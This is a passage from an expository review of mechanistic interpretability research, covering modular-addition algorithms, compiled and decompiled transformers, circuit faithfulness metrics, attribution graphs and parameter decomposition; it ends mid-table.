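The evidence for this account is unusually thorough. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the final scores. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 each closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency (the spacing on one circle). Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%.

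That last result shows how much the network relies on the five frequencies, but it also means that the procedure does the task better than the network. Strictly, the procedure describes a cleaned-up version of the network. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) raises a different objection, that the account doesn't explain how the feed-forward layer produces the values the formulas need.

### Clocks and pizzas

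Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the Clock and described an alternative. The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. They therefore compared ordinary transformers with ones whose attention was fixed to weight every position equally. Both kinds learned to add perfectly on a 59-hour clock.

In the Pizza procedure, the network averages the two points. For 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.067), which lies at 15°, half the angle of the correct answer. The numbers 6 and 7 also add to 1, and their midpoint lies at 195°, directly opposite. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to find the line nearest the midpoint, as if the circle were cut into slices. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU.

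The procedure fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 4 and 10, although the sums are different. The Pizza's scores therefore have an extra factor, which shrinks to zero for opposite numbers:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a network with fixed attention, this formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock's formula explained 75%. With three circles, that network was 91.4% accurate, because each circle compensated for some of the others' failures. An ordinary transformer with three circles was 100% accurate. Most networks with intermediate amounts of attention fell on one side of a sharp boundary between the two procedures, though some may have combined them.

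Even these two procedures covered only a minority of the networks. 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in nearly perfect circles, as did between 6% and 12% of transformers with two to four layers. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. In 2023, it looked as if networks trained on one simple task could learn several algorithms.

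### A common algorithm at a higher level

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the procedures are versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which gives the conditions under which remainders determine a number. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. You can therefore add on a 91-hour clock by adding on a 7-hour clock and a 13-hour clock, then finding the number from 0 to 90 that matches both results.

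This exact method is impossible with 59 or 113 hours, because both numbers are prime, but a hidden unit can do something similar. It is active when the answer belongs to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, which narrows down the answer. Another circle arranges the numbers in a different order, so its units narrow down the answer differently. Adding the scores picks out the number that fits best on all the circles. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

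They prove that the number of randomly chosen circles needed to separate the right answer clearly from the others grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours, and the number in their trained networks grew at about this rate. They could also replace the first layer's units with simple waves, usually without reducing accuracy. On a 66-hour clock, networks tended to use frequencies that share a factor with 66, which make the approximate remainders exact. The main exception, a network with one hidden layer and no learned encoding of the numbers, used every available frequency.

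McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of links that stays the same whichever data structure a programmer uses. At this level of description, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. But the description is general because it leaves out how a network combines its two inputs, which is where the two differ.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, disputes even that difference. It examines the values entering all the hidden units of one frequency together, including in a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both of those networks, the values formed the flat disc of midpoints that the Pizza predicts, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation. The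 paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

Some differences remain. A network that received its two numbers side by side, without adding or averaging them first, formed a four-dimensional doughnut shape instead of a disc. The final scores of Zhong and colleagues' two main networks also differed in how much they depended on the gap between the inputs, and a shared disc in the first hidden layer doesn't explain that difference.

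He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, help explain how hidden units can produce the Clock's products without multiplying the inputs. In their networks, each unit has one frequency and a phase φ, which shifts its wave along the circle. The wave in its outgoing weights has twice that phase. For their theory, they replace ReLU with squaring, so a unit's contribution to the score for c is proportional to

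(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² · cos(wc + 2φ)

If the phases are evenly spread, the average of these contributions is

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos w(a + b − c)

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor much like the Pizza's. A single unit is unreliable, but errors cancel across the group. He and colleagues compare this to majority voting. *Modular addition without black-boxes* likewise treats the feed-forward layer as doing numerical integration, which estimates a continuous total from many samples.

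The networks give the same answers and, in the cases that McCracken and colleagues tested, use the same general method of adding up waves. The frequencies and individual weights vary with the random numbers each network started from. By Moschovakis's strict standard, networks with different numbers of circles would run different algorithms, but someone who wants to know why they all succeed could reasonably say they all run the same one.

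The analyst's choice of coordinates can also hide an algorithm. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) labels each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed number must be raised to produce it. On a 7-hour clock, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, or 5. Multiplying two numbers therefore means adding their labels, and with these labels the network needs only a few frequencies.

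### Networks compiled from programs

Researchers can avoid guessing a network's algorithm by choosing the algorithm first. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) present *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some instructions change the value at each position separately, like a feed-forward layer. Others select positions and average their values, like an attention head.

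One program finds what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Given "xacx", it marks the letters 1, 0, 0, 1, then averages the marks up to each position to get 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled transformer, the running sum at each position has 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. One feed-forward layer computes the marks, and one attention head averages them.

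Compilation guarantees that the two levels match, as with Rumelhart and McClelland's Pascal compiler. Compiled networks are therefore a useful test for interpretability tools, which ought to recover the program. But they are unrealistically tidy, because each variable has its own part of the running sum. When Lindner and colleagues used training to compress the networks into fewer dimensions, less important variables began to overlap and unnecessary ones disappeared. A tool that works on compiled networks may fail on trained ones.

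### Recovering programs from trained networks

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates transformers into programs. It proves that a GPT-2-type transformer has an exact equivalent in the paper's version of RASP, provided that the transformer's rescaling steps can be replaced with linear ones. The exact program can be enormous. For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, a one-layer transformer became 56 lines of code and a four-layer one became 16,201,616.

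Their method then removes lines that have little effect on the output and, where it can, replaces learned matrices with standard operations such as "find the same token". Both programs shrank to equivalent three-line versions, which count how often each letter occurs and choose the most common one. The long and short programs are in the same language, so writing a network as a program isn't enough to explain it without also finding out how much of the program can be deleted.

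They count a short program as successful if it makes all the same predictions as the transformer on at least 90% of inputs. Success was closely related to whether a transformer trained on strings of up to 50 tokens could also handle strings of up to 150:

| Type of task | Handled longer strings | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting and copying | Programs recovered for 8 of 8 tasks | 0 of 3 |
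| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | Programs recovered for 9 of 14 languages | 0 of 3 |

For sorting, the recovered program repeatedly looks for the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote. For brackets nested up to four deep, the recovered program compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets and allows the string to end only when they are equal.

A failure to find a program is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues think that transformers that can't handle longer strings probably have no short program to find. But the method can miss a program that exists, for instance when the rescaling steps can't be made linear. This happened with brackets nested up to three deep, even though the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve. A task can also have more than one program. They found two quite different ones for copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring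 tokens repeats.

### Checking each step

The 90% standard compares only predictions. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a stricter test that also compares intermediate steps. It requires translations in both directions, from activations to the account's variables and back. They state four conditions, or axioms, each of which may fail on a small share of inputs:

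- Running the account from the beginning up to any step gives the same result as translating the network's activations at that step.
- Each step of the account is also correct on its own, when it starts from the network's translated activations.
- Replacing the network's first few steps with the account's leaves the output unchanged.
- Replacing any single step also leaves the output unchanged.

The first and third conditions are necessary because small errors in separate steps can build up.

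They tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer trained to solve 2-SAT problems, which ask whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list such as "A or B" and "B or not C". Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the transformer was 99.76% accurate. Efficient methods exist for this problem, but the transformer seems to use brute force. Its first layer collects the two parts of each clause. Five variables allow 32 choices of values, and the second layer has 34 hidden units that respond to formulas satisfied by particular choices. Strong activity in any of these units produces the answer "satisfiable".

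The account of the first layer identified the clauses correctly in every test formula, not counting the order of the two parts within each clause. Replacing that layer with the account changed about 4% of the final answers.

Palumbo and colleagues compared two accounts of the 34 hidden units. In the simple one, a unit is active if any choice on its list satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which allow some choices to make a unit less active. The simple account got at least one unit wrong on about 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the trees. But putting the simple account into the network changed only 0.3% of the answers, while the trees changed 1.3%. A test based on outputs alone would therefore favour the account that describes the network's internal state less accurately. For both replacements, the researchers had to set active units to an artificially high value,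 without which the replacements changed about 13% and 25% of the answers.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition. The account matched the network perfectly when they treated two intermediate states as equal if they had the same later effects. It failed on every input when they instead compared the intermediate values rounded to one decimal place. The angle-addition procedure therefore correctly describes what its middle step achieves, but the network's numbers are not quite the sines and cosines in the formulas.

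### Using an explanation in a proof

An explanation can also be judged by how much work it saves. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They used explanations of these networks to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy.

The networks have one attention head and no feed-forward layer. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. Even if the input is one 61 and three 60s, the 61 gets about 53% of the attention.

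The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, without using this mechanism. It gives the exact accuracy and amounts to carrying out the tensor description in full for every input.

A shorter proof uses the network's overall structure. For the input 7, 61, 30, 12, the researchers prove that the network must be right if it is right on certain simpler inputs. These keep the largest number and the last number, and fill the other places with at most one further number from the list, as in 7, 61, 7, 12 and 30, 61, 30, 12. Many of the original inputs share the same simpler ones, so there are far fewer cases to check. The proof is called cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

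Still shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size. They group together all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst about the details. The average results were:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million |
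| Sub-cubic, without a refinement for adding up uneven terms | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude estimate of one minor component | 0.0003% | 2 million |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less work than checking every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the work by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks whose attention fitted the simple account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for measuring both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

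But a weak guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, because the guarantee has to hold even if everything left unexplained does as much harm as possible. In the real networks, the small leftover terms mostly have little effect. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors would combine, they overestimated the total error by orders of magnitude, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from one part of a network to the next.

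## How much of a language model's computation does a circuit capture?

Gross and colleagues' networks for finding the largest of four numbers have one attention head each. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144, and nobody can test it on every possible sentence. Researchers therefore look for a circuit that performs one narrow task. The circuit's faithfulness score measures how well the model still does that task when they ablate everything outside the circuit.

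### The indirect-object circuit

The best-studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). GPT-2 small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. On 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model scored the right name above the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two scores was 3.56.

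Wang and colleagues propose that the model follows three steps. It finds all the names so far (Mary, John, John), removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. To find the responsible heads, they worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence, but replaced what one head sends along a chosen path with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the score gap shrank, the head mattered through that path. This led to 26 heads of seven types:

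| Type of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Marks the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Induction | Uses that mark, at the second "John", to locate the first |
| Duplicate-token | Looks back from the second "John" to the first and records its position |
| S-inhibition | Collects this information at the end of the sentence and turns the name movers away from "John" |
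| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name when researchers ablate the name movers |

The evidence for the last step is good. When Wang and colleagues passed a name through a name mover head's matrices, as if the head attended only to that name, the name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time. For an average head, this happened less than 20% of the time.

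The middle step matches the written procedure less closely, because the model mainly avoids a position in the sentence instead of removing a name. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first appeared, and the position signal has the greater effect. Changing the position information from the duplicate-token and induction heads had at least 88% of the effect of changing the S-inhibition heads' own output. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

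The procedure still helped Wang and colleagues find a weakness in the model. They inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. Both names then occur twice, so the second step leaves no name to output. On such passages the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

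### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names. They did the same to the circuit's own heads at positions where they have no role in it. The score gap fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the gap while using 1.1% of the combinations of head and position. But they left all the feed-forward layers in place, and the model can't do the task if all of those after the first are removed. The circuit is therefore a small part of the attention heads' work, and it depends on feed-forward layers that aren't included in the 1.1%.

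A high faithfulness score is also easier to get than it seems. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's gap, closer than the 26-head circuit did.

Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria. If a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one, either would pass the faithfulness test despite being only half of the mechanism. To test completeness, the researchers ablated the same heads in the circuit and in the full model, then checked whether the two still performed alike. The circuit and the model did so when the ablated heads were a random selection or all the heads of one type, while the simpler circuit failed these tests. But when the researchers searched for the worst selections, they found some that made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original gap. These selections mixed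 several types of head and usually had no obvious interpretation.

The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit matters, at least when certain other heads have been removed. All 26 heads passed, although removing the least important one changed the score gap by only about 1% of its original size.

### How the score depends on the test

The 87% figure comes from one way of testing the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in such a test, including what replaces an ablated value, whether to ablate whole components (nodes) or single connections between them (edges), and whether to treat each position in the text separately. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices.

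They then retested the indirect-object circuit. Scores were lower when they replaced values with ones from a single other sentence rather than an average, and when they ablated the other heads at every position instead of following the positions the circuit specifies. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. The version that best matches the original hypothesis, with specified edges and positions, had a median score well over 100%.

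A score above 100% means the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the whole model does. This can happen when some of the ablated parts work against the right answer. The aim is to match the model, so a score above 100% isn't a sign of an unusually good circuit.

The percentage also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the model's score gaps on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3. Averaging the gaps first gives 3.3/4.1, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. The circuit resembles the model on average but differs from it on many individual sentences, some of which Miller and colleagues found to have scores of tens of thousands of percent.

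Even when a network's algorithm is known, the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation used to find it. Miller and colleagues showed this with the compiled Tracr network that computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". One connection in it carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so under that ablation the connection isn't part of the circuit. It is part of the circuit when its value is replaced with zero, because that destroys the position information. Both circuits are correct answers to different questions, since the first takes the positions as given and the second includes supplying them. When the researchers judged three automatic search methods against the circuit that matched the type of ablation used, all three recovered it perfectly.

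Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. They recommend replacing values with zero to include the mechanism by which GPT-2 predicts that a name comes next, and replacing them with their average to study only how it selects between the names. A circuit can therefore have a definite score only for a question that specifies the ablation method.

### What newer benchmarks changed

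Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, deal with this problem by fixing the choices. Every test input comes with a set partner, which supplies the replacement values. Their faithfulness score is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the average score gap, C is the circuit, N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. If the gaps are 1 for the circuit, 4 for the network and −2 with everything ablated, the circuit scores 3/6, or 50%. Dividing the circuit's gap by the network's, as Wang and colleagues did, would give 25%.

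Mueller and colleagues also measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, rather than relying on a single circuit. They summarise the resulting curve in two ways. One score rises with performance, even above the original model's. The other is the distance from a perfect match with the original model, so 0 is best. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the best method had a distance of 0.02, compared with 0.75 for randomly chosen connections. On hard science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the distances were 0.18 and 0.74. Methods that chose whole components did much worse than those that chose connections.

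These distances can make a method look better than it is. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Slaying the Hydra* that the distances give the step from 50% to 51% of the components as much weight as the step from 1% to 2%, though nearly any ranking recovers the behaviour by the halfway point. Their own summary measure gives more weight to small circuits. They also measure how much ablating the circuit harms the task and subtract the average harm to other tasks, because ablating generally useful components would harm every task.

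A common set of rules makes methods easier to compare, but doesn't make the circuits they find general. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports tests of indirect-object circuits that kept 5% of GPT-2's connections. With one standard search method, faithfulness ranged from −0.85 to 0.42 across wordings of the task, and was sometimes negative even on the wording used to find the circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports scores under several kinds of ablation rather than only one.

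Different searches can also return different circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence of words, found in five Pythia models using words of different frequencies. In the largest model, two searches with words of similar frequency shared only about 39% of the connections that either had found. Yet the circuits worked on one another's inputs, and in the four larger models the connections common to most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Accuracy again depended on the test, and was up to 85 percentage points higher when all the outgoing connections of every selected component were kept, as in many studies, than when only the selected connections were.

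Some circuits vary less between searches. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models distinguish living things from objects, found that the circuits from three searches overlapped by 80% to 100% in each of four models. Circuits made of random connections did far worse. Searches can therefore find something real in a model even when their results are not unique.

### Attribution graphs

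An attention head or a feed-forward layer can do many unrelated jobs, so a label such as "name mover" may fit only one of them. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic look for smaller parts by training a substitute for a model's feed-forward layers. The substitute consists of millions of units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the running sum at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. Training makes these outputs resemble the original layers' outputs and penalises the use of many features. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely.

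A model with this substitute in place is called a replacement model. The largest one for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its top prediction for the next token matched the original model's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set included only prompts where the original predicted the correct next token with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases and the original's mistakes.

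A substitute whose output differs from the original model's half the time can't explain a particular answer. So for each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They add an error term to the substitute's output at each layer to correct its difference from the original. They also freeze some rescaling factors and the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from each other position, at their values in the original run. The local model's output then matches the original's exactly by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the features are good. Useless features would match just as well, because the error terms would make up the difference.

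The freezing makes the input to each feature a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of them, so the researchers remove the least influential parts of the graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes can remain, and the researchers group them by hand.

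For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In its graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote the matching initials, and these lead to features that promote "DAG". Suppressing one word's features in the original model weakened the features for its initial. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the grouping and labelling, discusses a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Separate studies of a Claude model and Llama 3.1 8B found that both retrieve the state before its capital.

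Such an account stops at the error terms, which affect later features but have no causes shown in the graph. In one example graph, about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest could be traced only to error terms. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a disguised request for malicious software, but nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request.

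Freezing the attention patterns leaves out how the model computed them, and the error terms don't measure this omission. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that token because it followed "Aunt". A graph for the indirect-object task would have the same problem, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

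The Anthropic researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their detailed examples come from these successes. That fraction is based on a judgment about whether people learned something from a graph, while the 50% figure comes from comparing predictions, regardless of whether anyone understands the features.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether changing features has the effects that the graphs predict. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in a graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. The local replacement model and the original responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew over later layers. Any trained substitute may reach the same outputs by other means, which is one reason some researchers try to divide the model's own weights instead.

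### What the missing part could be

The part of the behaviour that a circuit leaves out might be noise, meaning many small effects with no consistent role in the task, but connections that look like noise can still affect accuracy. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, some connections appeared only in the circuits for one group of word frequencies. Only 1% to 2% of them turned up in every repeated search, so the search may choose among them more or less at random, and a circuit made of these connections alone had an accuracy of zero. The model still uses them, since adding them to the connections that all the groups shared raised accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, while adding the same number of random connections raised it by only 1 to 3.

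Alternatively, the model may have a second mechanism for the same behaviour. The duplicate-token and induction heads both output information about where the repeated name first appeared, so even the known circuit computes this in two ways. Other mechanisms outside the circuit could explain why Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model so differently. The mechanism may also vary with the input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites research that found systematically different circuits in GPT-2 small for different sentence templates of the indirect-object task. A single circuit scored on the average of all the templates would not fit any of them exactly.

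Backup components make it harder to tell how much a circuit captures, because ablation can bring them into use. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the score gap fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the researchers added the eight most influential to the circuit. They suggest that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network.

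This makes the usual measure of importance misleading. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare the problem to a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle otherwise, so removing Suzy's throw doesn't change the outcome, even though her throw was the cause. Removing it does change the outcome if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits.

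Vaidyanathan and colleagues did the equivalent in GPT-2. With an ordinary intervention, the backups seemed more important than the name movers, with an effect of 0.74 compared with 0.14. When the researchers also held some later components at their normal values, and averaged over different choices of which to hold, the name movers' effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60. An effect of 0.60 is still substantial, which suggests that the backups do some of the copying even in an undamaged model.

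A list of the components that produce the answer in a normal run can leave out any backups that act only after other components are ablated, but a prediction of what the model will do under ablation has to include them. Including them doesn't change the three-step procedure, since a backup that copies "Mary" carries out the same last step as a name mover.

Finally, the account itself may be wrong. In an attribution graph, the labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature they would have labelled "say 'during'" was active on only some of them. The arrows can also be wrong. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a substitute model trained separately for each layer showed a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened one another. The cross-layer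 version merged the repeated Copenhagen features into features at the first layer. Its graph is much easier to read, but if the original model does contain the chain, the graph shows the wrong sequence of causes, even if its error terms are small.

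## Can the weights be divided into parts that describe the algorithm?

Researchers who divide a model's own weights into parts, rather than train a substitute for its layers, require the parts to add up to the original weights. They hope to describe the model exactly, as the tensor description does, and also to explain what each part does.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and that single neurons often do several unrelated jobs. They look instead for the division of the weights that gives the shortest description.

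### Dividing a small matrix

The first matrix of the four-input network is the sum of two simpler ones:

```
 1  -1   0   0        1  -1   0   0        0   0   0   0
-1   1   0   0    =  -1   1   0   0    +   0   0   0   0
 0   0   1  -1        0   0   0   0        0   0   1  -1
 0   0  -1   1        0   0   0   0        0   0  -1   1
```

Each of the two parts has rank one, which means that it computes a single number from the input and multiplies a fixed list by that number. The first part computes x₁ − x₂ and multiplies (1, −1, 0, 0) by it. The second does the same for the other pair. If a pair matches, its part outputs only zeros, so we can delete that part without changing the answer for that input.

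We could also divide the matrix into four parts that each read a single input number. These parts also have rank one and add up to the matrix. But on the input (1, 1, 0, 0), the part that reads x₁ writes (1, −1, 0, 0) and the part that reads x₂ writes (−1, 1, 0, 0), so the two cancel. Deleting both changes nothing, while deleting only one changes the verdict from "same" to "different".

The later versions of the method therefore count parts as unneeded on an input only if we can remove them in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), the division by single numbers needs two parts and the division by pairs needs none. Averaged over all 16 inputs of zeros and ones, the first needs two parts and the second needs one. The division by pairs is also more informative, because its parts match the first two of the three questions.

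### Learning the parts

Researchers find such parts by training them, because nobody can find them in a large network by inspection. In the first version of this approach, attribution-based parameter decomposition, Braun and colleagues let each part span the whole network. For each input, they estimated which parts mattered most, kept a fixed number of them, and trained those to reproduce the network's output, with a penalty on complicated parts. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, but each part took as much memory as the entire network, and the researchers had to guess in advance how many parts an input would need.

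Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, restricted each part to rank one and to a single matrix. They also trained a second network to predict how much each part matters on each input, as a number g from 0 to 1. During training, they replaced each weight matrix with

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where m = g + (1 − g)r for each part

Here v determines what a part reads, u is the list it writes, and r is a random number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the part always stays. If g is 0, r determines how much of the part remains. Training keeps the output close to the original and penalises high values of g, so a part gets a high value only if the output would change without it.

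This version also worked on toy networks. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, then tried it on GPT-2 small with only two sentences, one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and one about the golfer Tiger Woods. They found 96 active parts. Suppressing one or two of them in the first feed-forward layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport. They warn that when most parts are inactive, training can add new computation to them, so that the result no longer describes the original model. As a precaution, they replaced only some of the matrices at a time.

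*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces the latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Random removals rarely find the most damaging combination, so VPD adds an adversarial search for the values of r that disturb the output most. It also penalises parts that matter on many inputs, and includes a leftover matrix that makes the sum exact.

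### The lookup table

Bushnaq and colleagues use a deliberately useless decomposition to explain why unneeded parts must be removable in any combination. For each text in the training data, it has an invented set of weights that gives the network's output on that text and is labelled as needed only there. A last part, labelled as never needed, makes the total equal the real weights. Each text then needs only one part, and the output is always right. But anyone could build this decomposition without looking inside the network, and it would not help with a new text.

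The strict rule excludes the lookup table because, while the network runs on one text, the adversary can leave in the parts for thousands of others, and these would ruin the output. A lookup table also made it possible to match any algorithm to a network, but that table was in the alignment map, and no comparable rule excluded it.

The rule also means that explanations of single cases can be combined into an explanation of the model. If one set of parts explains the output on one text and another set explains it on a second text, the two sets together should still give about the right output on both.

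### A language model in ten thousand parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to lists of numbers and back. They allowed 38,912 rank-one parts, of which training used about 10,000. On average, 205 mattered at each token.

Many parts have recognisable roles. One responds to the word "it", and another to words about time and place, such as "December" and "South". A pair of parts, one in a query matrix and one in a key matrix, makes the model attend to recent tokens. This pair works through several attention heads, so a circuit made of whole heads would split its function among them.

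With every part switched on and the leftover matrix removed, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 82% of its training. When the researchers scaled each part by its predicted importance, which removes the unneeded ones, the model did about as well as the original had after 9%. The shorter description is therefore still an approximation, and the near-exact one needs all the parts.

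Their study of the sentence "The princess lost her crown" shows the difference. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers first searched for the fewest parts that still produce "her" when everything else is removed, and found six. Four carry the information that a princess is female from the word "princess" to the word "lost". The other two detect the verb and raise the scores of pronouns that could follow it. With only these six parts, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.895. The same parts also work for "The lady lost her crown".

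The set of six leaves out parts that affect the prediction, though it would be easy to publish as the model's algorithm. When an adversary could put back any combination of the discarded parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. The search had discarded parts whose effects cancel out when combined. A new search that included the adversary kept 150 parts, and even then the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim to understand all 150. They suspect that most circuits in the literature have the same defect as the set of six, because other researchers rarely test against an adversary.

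### Editing one part by hand

If a part does what its label says, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part that detects whether the current token begins an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They left what it detects unchanged but changed its output to promote the letter "o", so that the model would turn its emoticons into surprised faces. The probability of "o" rose after tokens that begin an emoticon, as intended.

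They compared the manual edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA did less damage to the surrounding text than the manual edit did, but more to text in general. With 947 examples, it was better on both measures. The researchers say they picked a favourable case, since a few parts of the model deal almost only with emoticons. Still, the description passed the test of being used to edit the actual weights.

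### How much robustness is enough?

The adversary searches in steps, and more steps find worse combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical:

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
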